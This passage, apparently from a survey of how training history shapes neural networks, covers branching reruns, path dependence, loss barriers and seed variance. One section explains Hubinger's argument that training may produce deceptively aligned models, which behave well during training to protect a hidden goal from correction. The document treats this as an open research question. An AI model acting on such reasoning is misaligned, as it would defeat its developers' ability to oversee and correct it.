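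Some other effects were too small to distinguish from noise. When the researchers tried to speed up learning on OpenBookQA in the smaller model, using a search method that compares meanings instead of keywords, accuracy went from 15.2% to 13.6%. The unchanged branches had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so this is not evidence of an effect in either direction. Three branches are also very few for estimating noise. In one condition, all three had the same accuracy, and the resulting standard deviation of 0.0 is surely too low.

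The gender-bias study used sentences with two professions and a pronoun, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The model has to identify which profession the pronoun refers to. Nadkarni and colleagues selected sentences that the model got right when the pronoun fitted the profession's stereotype and wrong when it didn't. In training documents that mentioned those professions, they changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender, which altered less than 1% of the tokens. The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences narrowed in both models, for both male- and female-stereotyped professions, and it narrowed more in the smaller model. But the larger OLMo model's results come from only 29 and 18 sentence pairs, so a single pair can move a score by several points. The Pythia team had earlier also reduced bias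 by swapping pronouns late in pretraining.

In the studies of facts and exam questions, then, the matched documents were only one cause of what the model learned. One possible reason is that the searches were imprecise. GPT-5 judged a sample of the matches and rated 10 to 61% of them, depending on the question set and search method, as containing enough information to answer the question. The searches may also have missed useful documents. Other useful documents may have appeared in earlier batches, which Nadkarni and colleagues did not change, or the model may have combined several documents that individually don't state the fact.

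Their branches also stopped at the end of the altered batches. The results therefore describe a model a few thousand steps into pretraining, and a model that lacks a fact at step 2,000 could still learn it from later text.

### Suppressing internal structure during training

Researchers can also interfere with what develops inside the network during the rerun. The more common experiment is to remove a component from a finished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that this shows the model relies on the component now, but not that the component's formation caused an ability to develop. The rest of the network may also have adapted to a component it did not need.

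An early experiment on how a model's properties form used BERT, a language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads learn to attend from a word to grammatically related words, for example from a verb to its object. This pattern appears abruptly in training, and soon afterwards the model becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues tested whether the improvement depends on the pattern. Comparing finished models gave no evidence that it does, since the strength of the pattern did not correlate with grammatical ability across 25 BERT models with different seeds.

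They therefore added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

The sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words in a pair. A positive $\lambda$ penalises the pattern and a negative one rewards it.

After 100,000 steps, models trained with the penalty picked the grammatical sentence in a pair 67% of the time, compared with 74% for ordinary models and 50% for guessing. By 300,000 steps the figures were 62% and 75%. Each condition had three seeds, and both gaps are a little under two standard errors, so the evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming. The penalty also raised the loss, so it may have damaged the models generally, but by 300,000 steps the penalised models had nearly caught up on a broad language benchmark (73% against 74%) and not on grammar. This suggests that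 grammatical ability depends specifically on the penalised pattern. Rewarding the pattern instead left grammar scores at 74% after 100,000 steps and made the loss much worse.

The timing of the penalty also mattered. When Chen and colleagues applied it for only the first 3,000 steps, the model had a slightly lower loss than an ordinary one at 100,000 steps (1.75 against 1.77), but by 300,000 steps both had a loss of 1.55. An effect measured partway through training can disappear by the end. The worst time to lift the penalty was around step 6,000, when the penalised model was still acquiring a different strategy, which apparently relied more on distant context than on grammar.

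Later researchers asked whether induction heads are a similar prerequisite for in-context learning. In the small transformer with 19 adjustable quantities, three make up an induction head. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* reports that these three still developed, slightly faster, when the others were switched off. Induction heads can therefore form without the rest of such a network, but the experiment doesn't show what depends on them.

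Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) approached that second issue in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by removing the training signal for copying. They trained a one-billion-weight model with Pythia's recipe, but excluded from the loss the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could predict from an earlier repetition. Those tokens stayed in the model's input. For a control model, they excluded the same number of tokens at random. At step 5,000, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the control with 93.5%, but the model trained without the signal for copying reached 13.3%.

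Şahin and colleagues then tested tasks whose answers need not appear in the prompt, such as giving Egypt's capital after seeing examples for Greece and China. Averaged over 34 tasks, the ordinary model scored 20.6% and the copy-suppressed model 19.5%. In some tasks the right answer appeared among the worked examples, so copying could help. With such examples excluded, the copy-suppressed model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The copy-suppressed model had only one head with a strong induction pattern, which developed gradually, while the ordinary model had 12.

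This limits what Olsson's earlier intervention can establish. Şahin and colleagues found that copying accounts for most of the sudden jump in Olsson's measure, which compares the loss early and late in a passage. When they applied the measure only to tokens that copying cannot predict, the ordinary model showed no jump. So induction heads probably cause the jump, but models can learn to infer a task from examples without that jump. But the experiment reduced copying without eliminating it, and the main comparison used one seed per condition. Two further seeds and a 2.8-billion-weight model showed similar trends.

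A third case concerns the neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class, which Saphra described as dispensable. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, investigated why networks form them at all. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

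where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. In ResNet-50, selectivity in the early and middle layers shot up during the first pass through the data and fell again over the next few passes. Removing the most selective neurons did more damage during this early period than it did later.

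Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in those layers, starting at different times. A strong penalty from the start lowered accuracy throughout training, but the same penalty made little difference when it began after the first of 90 passes. They conclude that selective neurons in these layers of a finished network are largely left over from the start of training, when they were useful. This fits the result Saphra described, since neurons can matter early and be dispensable later. It is unknown why they matter early, but one suggestion is that the network initially behaves almost like a linear function, so later layers can directly reuse crude class detectors from earlier ones. The experiments covered only ResNets trained on one image collection, and a strong penalty on a nearly random network might disrupt learning for reasons unrelated to selectivity.

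### Interactions and backup causes

Ranadive and colleagues also lifted the penalty after the first few passes, and the network slowly recovered over 20 or more further passes. The penalty did lasting harm only when it was applied both early and late, so it makes little sense to ask how much of the damage came from the early part.

An invented example makes the problem exact. Suppose a model can start from initial weights A or B and train on data X or Y, and each combination produces the following score for some trait:

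| | Data X | Data Y |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights A | 10 | 10 |
| Initial weights B | 10 | 50 |

Starting from A and X, changing only the weights or only the data has no effect, but changing both adds 40 points. Starting from B and Y, the model that has the trait, reverting either the weights or the data removes all 40 points. Judged by the first test, neither cause is responsible for any of the trait, while judged by the second, each is responsible for all of it.

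What the table does determine is the size of the interaction, which is how far the combined effect departs from the sum of the separate ones:

$$50 - 10 - 10 + 10 = 40$$

If this quantity were zero, each cause would add the same amount regardless of the other, and the credit would be easy to divide. Otherwise, dividing it requires an extra rule. One such rule, the Shapley value from game theory, averages each cause's contribution over the orders in which the causes could be introduced. Here it would give 20 points to the weights and 20 to the data. This is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show it to be right or wrong.

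Averaging over seeds doesn't solve the problem either, because the result depends on how many seeds produce weights like B. Switching the data from X to Y would raise the average score by 20 points if half of them did, but by only 4 if one in ten did. A developer can still usefully say that the trait needs both B and Y.

Backup causes create the opposite difficulty. Suppose two sets of documents are each enough to give a model some trait. Removing either set alone leaves the trait in place, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither causes it. This may also partly explain why the models in *Rewriting History* learned so many facts without the matched documents.

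Deleting every exact copy of a text from the training data does not always stop a model from reproducing it. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated a test in which a model has to complete a text word for word even though the exact text never appeared in its training data. The model completed 74.4% of the texts, so it must have pieced them together from other material.

Removing some training data can strengthen the effect of other data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments by Borkar and colleagues in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data made the model memorise more of the personal information that remained.

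To detect backups, researchers have to remove several suspects together, or add each one to a run that has none of them. Testing every combination of five suspects takes 32 conditions. Methods that use gradients to estimate each document's influence need far less retraining, but they usually predict the effect of one small removal at a time, so they can miss backups too.

### What the experiments cost

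Suppose a developer wants to know how the effect of some change depends on when it happens. They could branch the run at ten evenly spaced points, from 0% to 90% of the way through, and train each branch to the end. The branches would cover 100%, 90% and so on down to 10% of a run, which adds up to 5.5 full runs. With two conditions (changed and unchanged) and five seeds for each, the total is 55 full runs. That is infeasible for a large commercial model, and even for a small one it is a lot of computation to use on a single change.

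Storage is a smaller obstacle. A full checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per weight: two for the weight in the format used for most of the arithmetic, four for a more precise copy, and four for each of Adam's two averages. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 98 gigabytes per checkpoint. Saving 154 checkpoints, as the Pythia project did, would take about 15 terabytes. Keeping only the two-byte weights would take about 2 terabytes, which may help explain why public checkpoints often lack the optimiser's state.

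Researchers can reduce the computing needed by using the same unchanged branches as the baseline for every change they test. In the example above, testing four changes would take 220 full runs with separate baselines but 137.5 with a shared one. Branching late in training also takes less computing because little of the run remains, but it can't reveal effects that depend on early training. Researchers can also stop each branch soon after the change, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, but then they don't learn whether the effect lasts. If they only want to know when an outcome became fixed, they can branch without any deliberate change and see how much the results still vary.

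Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced computation further by running ten experiments in one training run. They trained models of up to 2.7 billion weights and changed 1.8% of the training data. For example, they added descriptions of fictional entities for one experiment and answers to benchmark questions for another. The combined run reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies, and the changes had little effect on the model's overall performance.

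Experiments that share a training run may affect each other's results. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore devised a test that checks for such interference before the main run, using short continuations of training from an existing checkpoint. They found little interference among their ten experiments, but the test detected known dependencies between benchmarks, which suggests that it can detect interference when it exists. The ten experiments mostly concerned unrelated behaviours. Several suspected causes of the same trait would be much more likely to interact, and a single run containing all of them could not show which ones mattered.

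## Whether different training runs end in the same place

A branching experiment shows what a change did in one run. The same change could have a different effect in another run, depending on how sensitive finished models are to the details of their training. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) calls this sensitivity path dependence and describes two extremes. When path dependence is highest, what a network learns early varies between runs and largely decides how the network turns out. When it is lowest, similar runs end with the same behaviour whatever order they learned things in, and late training often replaces what early training built.

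### Eight questions and how to measure them

Hebbar and Hubinger divided path dependence into eight questions and left them for experimenters to answer. In the table, $P$ is any measured property of a model, such as its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

| Question | A way to measure it |
|---|---|
| How much do runs vary? | Train with many seeds and take the standard deviation of $P$ |
| Do small changes to the setup matter? | Change one detail of the recipe and compare the shift in $P$ with the noise floor |
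| Do outcomes form distinct clusters? | Plot $P$ for many seeds and test for more than one peak |
| Are the clusters stable? | Assign each run's checkpoints to clusters and count the runs that switch |
| Does the half-trained model predict the finished one? | Correlate $P$ at the halfway checkpoint with $P$ at the end, across runs |
| Do early interventions last? | Make a brief change in an early branch and measure its effect at the end |
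| Do circuits survive? | Find the circuit for a task in an early checkpoint and test whether the finished model still relies on it |
| Does a formula for the bias exist that skips the history? | Score possible solutions by a fixed rule and test whether the score predicts which one training finds |

One such fixed rule would be that training finds the solution with the fewest parts. If no such rule works, researchers would have to predict what the first tenth of training builds, then what the next tenth adds, and so on to the end.

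Hebbar and Hubinger suspected that the eight answers go together, but they had no proof. They were unsure even about two basic ways to predict a finished model, from its own halfway checkpoint or from another finished run. Using a single scale from high to low path dependence means assuming that when one method works well, the other works badly. Dahiya and Blondin's name-completion task fits that assumption, because the early dip in accuracy was a poor guide to the finished model but other runs developed in the same way. In other cases, both methods could work, or neither.

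### The case for high path dependence

Once one mechanism handles part of a task, the loss on that part is low, so gradient descent does little to build an alternative. Whichever mechanism forms first can therefore prevent the other from forming.

Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) uses the example of a classifier whose two classes differ in both colour and shape. Trained networks consistently go by colour when the two conflict. In a toy version, let $c$ and $s$ be the contributions of colour and shape to the right answer, and let the loss be

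$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - c - s)^2$$

Colour's contribution $c$ and shape's contribution $s$ stop growing when $c + s = 1$. If colour's contribution grows nine times as fast, training ends at $c = 0.9$ and $s = 0.1$, and the model follows colour whenever the two conflict. If the developers instead hide the colours for the first part of training, shape's contribution grows to 1, the loss falls to zero, and showing the colours again doesn't change the model. The two models fit the training data equally well but give opposite answers when colour and shape conflict.

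If real training is like this, developers can check a model halfway through, when it may be easier to understand, and expect the result to hold at the end. Corrections made early would also last. But two laboratories with similar recipes might get models that behave differently, so a laboratory that wanted to reproduce another's safe model would have to copy the recipe exactly.

Hubinger cites repeated fine-tunings of BERT on the same data, which produced some models that handled unfamiliar sentences very differently. Hubinger also cites reinforcement learning runs with identical setups, where some runs learned the task and others learned almost nothing.

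### The case for low path dependence

A large network's parameters can change in so many directions that training may nearly always be able to get from a worse solution to a better one. The end state would then depend on which solutions the training procedure is biased toward, and hardly at all on the path taken.

The best-known evidence is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but gets unseen examples right only after much more training. In the arithmetic tasks where researchers first saw it, the network eventually arrives at an exact algorithm, whatever it was doing before. In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton compared grokking with ordinary steady learning on three simple tasks and found that both led to the same features. But the networks differed by up to ten times in how efficiently they encoded those features, so the way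 a network learned did affect its weights.

Language models also develop in similar ways. Induction heads form at about the same point in many models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that models' predictions first follow the frequencies of single words and short phrases, then increasingly those of longer phrases. It reports the same pattern in non-transformers.

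Hubinger's talk also draws on work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared how often gradient descent finds a given solution with how often random weights that fit the data produce it. The two probabilities were similar. If this holds generally, the answer to the last of the eight questions is close to yes, because a researcher could predict the outcome of training from the random-weight distribution alone.

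If path dependence is low, developers could predict a model's final state without knowing its training history, and laboratories using similar recipes would get similar models. But a change late in training could invalidate the result of an early check. Hebbar and Hubinger describe a run in which a safe-looking component persists through most of training until a more powerful one forms and replaces it. Corrections made early in training would be just as likely to disappear. In 2022, Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered high path dependence plausible too.

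### Two arguments about deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned model has a goal its developers did not intend, and it behaves well in training only to stop training from changing that goal. It behaves in training exactly as a model with the intended goal would, so which of the two models training produces depends on inductive bias. Hubinger argues that deception is likely under both high and low path dependence, for different reasons.

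He compares three kinds of model, all of which perform perfectly in training. An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to the goal, roughly "whatever these people want", and works out what that is. A deceptively aligned model has an unrelated long-term goal.

The argument for the high case depends on the order in which a model learns things. A model first acquires proxies, which are rough stand-ins for the intended goal. For example, one game-playing agent learned to go right instead of fetching a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Further training improves both the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world, with diminishing returns to each. The model will therefore probably learn what its training rewards before its proxies are perfect. At that point, it knows more about the intended goal than it uses.

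Gradient descent could fix this by building a pointer to that knowledge, but an accurate pointer is hard to build, just as a duckling that follows the first thing it sees may end up following a human. Gradient descent could instead turn the existing proxies into long-term goals. A model whose goal is to get coins in the distant future has a reason to do whatever training rewards now, so it immediately uses everything it has learned about its training. Hubinger thinks this is the shorter path. Once the model has such a goal, the goal no longer affects its score, so training doesn't correct it.

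Under low path dependence the order doesn't matter, and Hubinger asks which kind of model is simplest to specify. All three models need the same knowledge of the world and ability to plan, so they differ only in the goal. Suppose training favours each model in proportion to $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the goal's description in bits. If the intended goal takes 60 bits and the simplest long-term goal takes 20 (both numbers are invented), training favours the deceptive model by a factor of $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. A pointer to the intended goal may be shorter than the goal itself, but its length also grows with the complexity of what the developers want. A preference for fast computation disfavours the deceptive model, because it has to keep working out that cooperation serves its goal.

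Researchers could in principle use checkpoints to see whether models acquire accurate goals before they learn about their own training. If models do, the high-case argument fails. Hubinger thinks this order is more plausible for simple objectives such as predicting text. The order doesn't matter for the low-case argument, which depends on how strongly training favours simplicity over speed.

Hubinger also gives a cruder version of the low-case argument: there are more possible deceptive models because their goals can be almost anything. The same reasoning would predict that ordinary training usually finds networks that fit the training data and fail on everything else, since these are also extremely numerous, but it seldom does. The argument therefore works only if possible models are weighted by simplicity, and it is unclear how to measure the length of a goal in a real network's weights.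 Both arguments also assume that training is varied enough for the model to understand exactly what its developers want.

### The branching test

Because each gradient depends on the steps before it, some dependence on order is unavoidable. One small step on data from source A followed by one on source B gives slightly different weights from the same steps in the other order:

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 \, (H_B \, g_A - H_A \, g_B)$$

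Here $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two gradients at the starting weights, and $H_A$ and $H_B$ describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. *Commutator Memory* (2026) uses the direction given by this formula to tell which source each of two trained language models saw first. The method was right in 92% of cases across four models, compared with 50% for guessing. The trace of that order fades with further training, but other small differences grow.

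Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, devised a test for when training stops amplifying such differences. They trained an image classifier for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random alterations to the images. Then they moved in a straight line from one copy's final weights, $W_1$, to the other's, $W_2$, and measured the error $E$ at 30 points along the way. The error barrier is

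$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\big) - \frac{E(W_1) + E(W_2)}{2}$$

If each copy misclassifies 8% of the test images and the worst point between them misclassifies 50%, the barrier is 42 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues treated anything under 2 points as no barrier. Two copies without a barrier between them are in the same basin, a connected region of low error.

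When the copies branched at the very start of training, only the smallest network had no barrier. For the others, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. But all the networks became stable fairly early. In two networks trained on small images, the barrier disappeared when the copies branched after 1.5% of training (VGG-16) and 3% (ResNet-20). In two trained on the larger ImageNet collection, it disappeared when they branched after 16% (Inception-v3) and 20% (ResNet-50).

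Copies that branch later also have less time to move apart, which could have produced this result by itself. So Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on the two small-image networks, giving every copy a full-length run after branching, and found the same barriers.

The copies in Frankle's test see different data for the rest of training. To find out how small a difference can produce a barrier, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, changed the weights of one copy once and trained both copies on identical data, with all other randomness removed. In ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start produced a barrier. The same small changes made 0.5% of the way through training produced much lower barriers, and halfway through, only very large changes produced a barrier. A wider, shallower network and a longer warm-up reduced the early sensitivity without eliminating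 it.

Longer training does not always make a model more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, and the last of these gave the largest barriers on two language tasks. An OLMo model fine-tuned on maths problems also became less stable with longer pretraining. The cause is unknown, though Kwok and colleagues suspect overfitting to the pretraining data. The early stability of image classifiers therefore doesn't show that a language model's later behaviour is settled early in pretraining.

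### Why a shared basin does not prove shared behaviour

The barrier is calculated from average error, so it can't show which examples a model gets wrong. Two classifiers that each misclassify 8% of the images may make entirely different mistakes and disagree on 16%, even though every point between them also has 8% error. The barrier also doesn't measure how the models behave on inputs unlike the test set.

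Frankle and colleagues counted the images that their copies classified differently and found no relationship between this count and the barrier. Copies that branched after the network became stable, early in training, ended in the same basin but generally disagreed about as often as copies that branched at the start. The result differed for networks from which they had removed most of the weights. In a reduced ResNet-20, disagreements fell from about 1,100 test images to about 350 once the network became stable, a larger drop than its better accuracy explains.

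Later studies also find varied behaviour within a basin. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), networks that did not fit their training data perfectly shared only a fraction of their correct predictions with others in the same basin, and even fewer with networks in other basins. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) tests the same idea by combining the predictions of several networks, which helps most when they make different mistakes. For convolutional networks, a type of image classifier, a group from one basin did almost as well as a group from several. But building such a group required information from other basins, so ordinary training may rarely produce this much variety. *Flat oceans* (2026) reports that even digit classifiers connected by a line of low loss can differ visibly in their outputs.

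Two networks can behave identically and still have a high barrier between them. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged, but averaging the original weights with the reordered ones mixes unrelated neurons, and the resulting network can perform badly. Kwok and colleagues tried to match up the neurons of their two copies before measuring the barrier. This didn't lower it, so the copies probably computed different functions.

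### Clusters of outcomes

In some language tasks, basins do correspond to behaviour. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), the source of Saphra's story about trapped text classifiers, compared fine-tuned copies of one BERT model that differed only in data order and in the initial weights of the last layer. In one task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat", although all three sentences use the same main words.

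Juneja and colleagues used the loss on ordinary sentences to sort trained models into basins, which are regions of low loss. Models in one basin tended to rely on words shared by the premise and the conclusion, which can make an invalid conclusion look valid, while models in the other were sensitive to grammar. A model's basin predicted how well it did on sentences designed to catch the shared-words shortcut. Sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises around a solution, was a much worse predictor. Since runs can become trapped in a basin, an early checkpoint might reveal which strategy a run will end with.

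Clusters can also explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers per size, each with its own seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the seeds split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. If a fraction $p$ of runs succeed, the average score is

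$$\bar{P} = p\,\mu_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,\mu_{\text{failure}}$$

where the two $\mu$'s are the average scores of the groups. As size increased, $p$ rose gradually. But a researcher who trains only one model per size sees a jump wherever a failing run happens to be followed by a successful one.

Training many large models from scratch would have been too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, and randomised the last attention layer and the output layer. They then trained each model further with 80 different seeds on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When 5% of the data was exam questions, most copies of the half-billion-weight model scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero, while the rest scored at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing.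 When more than 20% of the data was exam questions, all the copies scored about 25% or higher.

The split also appeared in the loss on the exam questions, so it was not a side effect of right-or-wrong scoring. The distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 seeds had a single peak, so a developer watching only that loss would have missed the two groups.

Training runs of a larger model can agree more or less than those of a smaller one. With 10% exam questions, runs of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model did not split into successes and failures as runs of the smaller one had. But Zhao and colleagues also trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit either of two rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, as English does, and the other relies on word order alone. With three layers, the models formed one group that applied the English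 rule about 70% of the time. With six layers, most seeds applied it every time, and some never did. Greater size may make runs more alike when some smaller models fail to learn an ability, and split them into groups when two rules both fit the data.

As with Saphra's text classifiers, some runs in the lower group may be slow rather than trapped. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it, but all ten seeds did at both 160 and 410 million weights, though at different steps.

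### Training on random labels first

A dramatic example of path dependence comes from deliberately starting training badly. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) first trained image classifiers to memorise random labels for copies of the training images with some pixels blanked out. They then continued training on the original images with the correct labels. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on unseen images.

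| Training with the correct labels | Random initial weights | After memorising random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With randomly altered images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With plain SGD, both versions fitted every training image, but the one that had first memorised random labels did far worse on new images. It had reached a solution close to its bad starting point. Once a network fits all its examples, the gradient almost vanishes, so SGD stays near that solution even if a better one exists elsewhere. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) shows that adding random noise to the labels keeps the weights moving. From a similar bad start with 48% test accuracy, training with this noise came within 1% of the usual result.

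The same network and data can show strong path dependence under one training recipe and almost none under another, at least in test accuracy. Robert Kirk, commenting on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, doubted that one answer would hold for most training processes. Hubinger agreed and added that developers could try to change the degree of path dependence.

### Deliberate nudges and feedback

Nearly all random starts may lead to the same outcome while a simple deliberate change leads to a different one. So the fact that training runs usually replicate well, which led some readers of the post to expect low path dependence, doesn't establish that it is low. A commenter gave the example of a small network trained on toy data. Penalizing the size of the weights during only the first 100 steps left the network with a different boundary between its two classes, and this difference lasted for at least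 5,000 steps.

Agreement between runs from random starts is weak evidence that training can't end somewhere else. If only one random start in $10^{15}$ leads to some outcome, no experimenter is likely to see it by chance. But choosing one option from $10^{15}$ takes only $\log_2 10^{15} \approx 50$ bits of information, and an instruction as short as "penalise large weights for 100 steps" can supply that much. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern. Test accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points across five plain SGD runs from random weights, but memorising random labels first lowered it by 29 points.

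Whether this counts as path dependence is partly a matter of definition. One could say it doesn't, because the path hardly matters among the runs that developers would ordinarily do. But variation between seeds and the effect of an early intervention are separate items among the eight questions, and one can be small when the other is large. A laboratory that gets the same model with every seed still can't assume that another laboratory's slightly different recipe will produce that model.

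Another objection is that path dependence in future systems may come mainly from models that influence their own training data, as they do in reinforcement learning. A small early lead for one strategy can then grow. A model that uses strategy A for 99% of its attempts gets little practice at strategy B, so A may keep improving even if B would eventually have been better.

Path dependence can arise without this kind of feedback, as it did in Juneja's and Liu's experiments, where the classifiers learned from fixed datasets. To estimate how much the feedback adds, researchers could branch a reinforcement learning run and let each copy learn from its own attempts, then repeat the experiment with both copies learning from the same recorded attempts. Any extra divergence in the first experiment would be a rough measure of the feedback's effect.

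## The effect of initial weights and random data order

Training runs on the same dataset can differ because of their random seeds, which set the initial weights and the data order. PolyPythias measures only the combined effect of the two in small language models, using ten runs per model size.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

To find out whether different seeds give the same answers, van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions and compared each run with one reference run of the same size. Models that guess at random agree on about a quarter of four-option questions, so the comparison has to allow for chance. Cohen's kappa does this:

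$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models pick the same option, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each model picks each option. Kappa is 1 if the models always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. If $p_e$ is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means the models pick the same option on 62.5% of the questions.

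On two sets of science questions, agreement between models trained with different seeds, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by about step 10,000, and stayed there until the end of training. Two finished models that differ only in their seed therefore disagree on roughly a third or more of these questions. Yet the models' average accuracy was much the same, with two exceptions.

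An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 questions, every seed gets the same 400 right and the same 200 wrong, and its result on each of the other 400 is as random as a coin toss. Each model then scores about 60%, with a standard deviation of only 1 point, because the coin tosses mostly average out. But any two models will have about 200 questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong.

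How much an average score varies between training runs is therefore a poor guide to how much a single answer varies. When a developer asks why a model gives a particular answer, that answer may be due to chance. Averaging also cancels out this randomness only if the answers to uncertain questions vary independently. When one ability affects many answers at once, as in the Qwen models that Zhao and colleagues trained on exam questions, the average scores of different runs can fall into separate groups.

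The early peak in agreement is odd, because at step 1,000 the models had barely begun to do better than guessing. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all started with the same wrong default answer. Their comparison of each checkpoint's answers with the same run's final answers fits this. At step 1,000, the kappa for that comparison was only about 0.5, so a model's answers were closer to those of other runs at the same step than to its own final answers.

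### Consistent phases and two bad runs

The timing of learning varied little between seeds. Accuracy began to improve near step 1,000, and so did the amount of grammatical and semantic information that probes could extract. Most of the probe scores were close to their final values by step 10,000. The probe curves of different model sizes also had nearly the same shape, with average correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. (Measures of social bias varied more between seeds, perhaps because the tests are unreliable.)

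Some of this regularity may come from the learning-rate schedule, which was the same in every run. The directions that the probes relied on changed fastest around step 2,000, roughly when the warm-up ended, and then changed more and more slowly as the learning rate fell. Because the schedule never varied, comparing seeds could hardly show whether a different one would move the phases.

Two of the fifty runs went wrong, both at the largest size, 410 million weights. Their loss spiked, their accuracy dropped suddenly, and they finished more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. To look for warning signs, van der Wal and colleagues computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorted the checkpoints into five recurring states. The stable runs went through the states in order.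 The two bad runs entered the third state early, never moved to the fourth, and later fell back to an earlier one.

The two bad runs left the normal path long before their test scores fell. This may be of limited use as an early warning, because van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy from an unfinished run's states. Two runs are also too few to show that other failures would look the same.

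### Models that improve while moving apart

A multiple-choice answer reveals only which option a model ranks highest. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities that models give to the next token. They used five PolyPythias seeds per size and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over 4,662 positions in ordinary text:

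$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $s$, and $p$ and $q$ are the two models' probabilities. The divergence is zero if the models assign identical probabilities. It can lead to very different conclusions from an agreement score. Two untrained models both spread their probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, so the divergence between them is close to zero, but their top choices would agree only by chance.

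Fehlauer and colleagues found four phases:

| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Every token about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Tokens in proportion to how common they are |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Tokens that depend on the context |
| 2,000 onwards | Falls slowly in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest | The same, with increasing accuracy |

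The second phase suggests that the shared default answer might be the option with the most common words, because models that rely mainly on word frequency will tend to choose the same options.

In the third phase, the models' predictions became less similar while each model's loss kept falling. This is possible because different changes to the predictions can lower the loss. Suppose that "She drank a cup of" continues with "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time. Two models that initially give every word the same probability make the same prediction. If one then learns "tea" first and the other learns "coffee" first, both have improved, but their predictions now differ.

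By the end of training, models trained from different seeds agreed closely on common tokens and on function words like "the" and "of". They differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they were further apart than before training. A trait that depends on rare words, such as what a model knows about an obscure person, probably varies more between seeds than the average loss suggests. Larger models converged with each other again faster, so the differences may be smaller in models much bigger than these. Fehlauer and colleagues also note that the early phases overlap with the warm-up.

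### Whether training erases the initial weights

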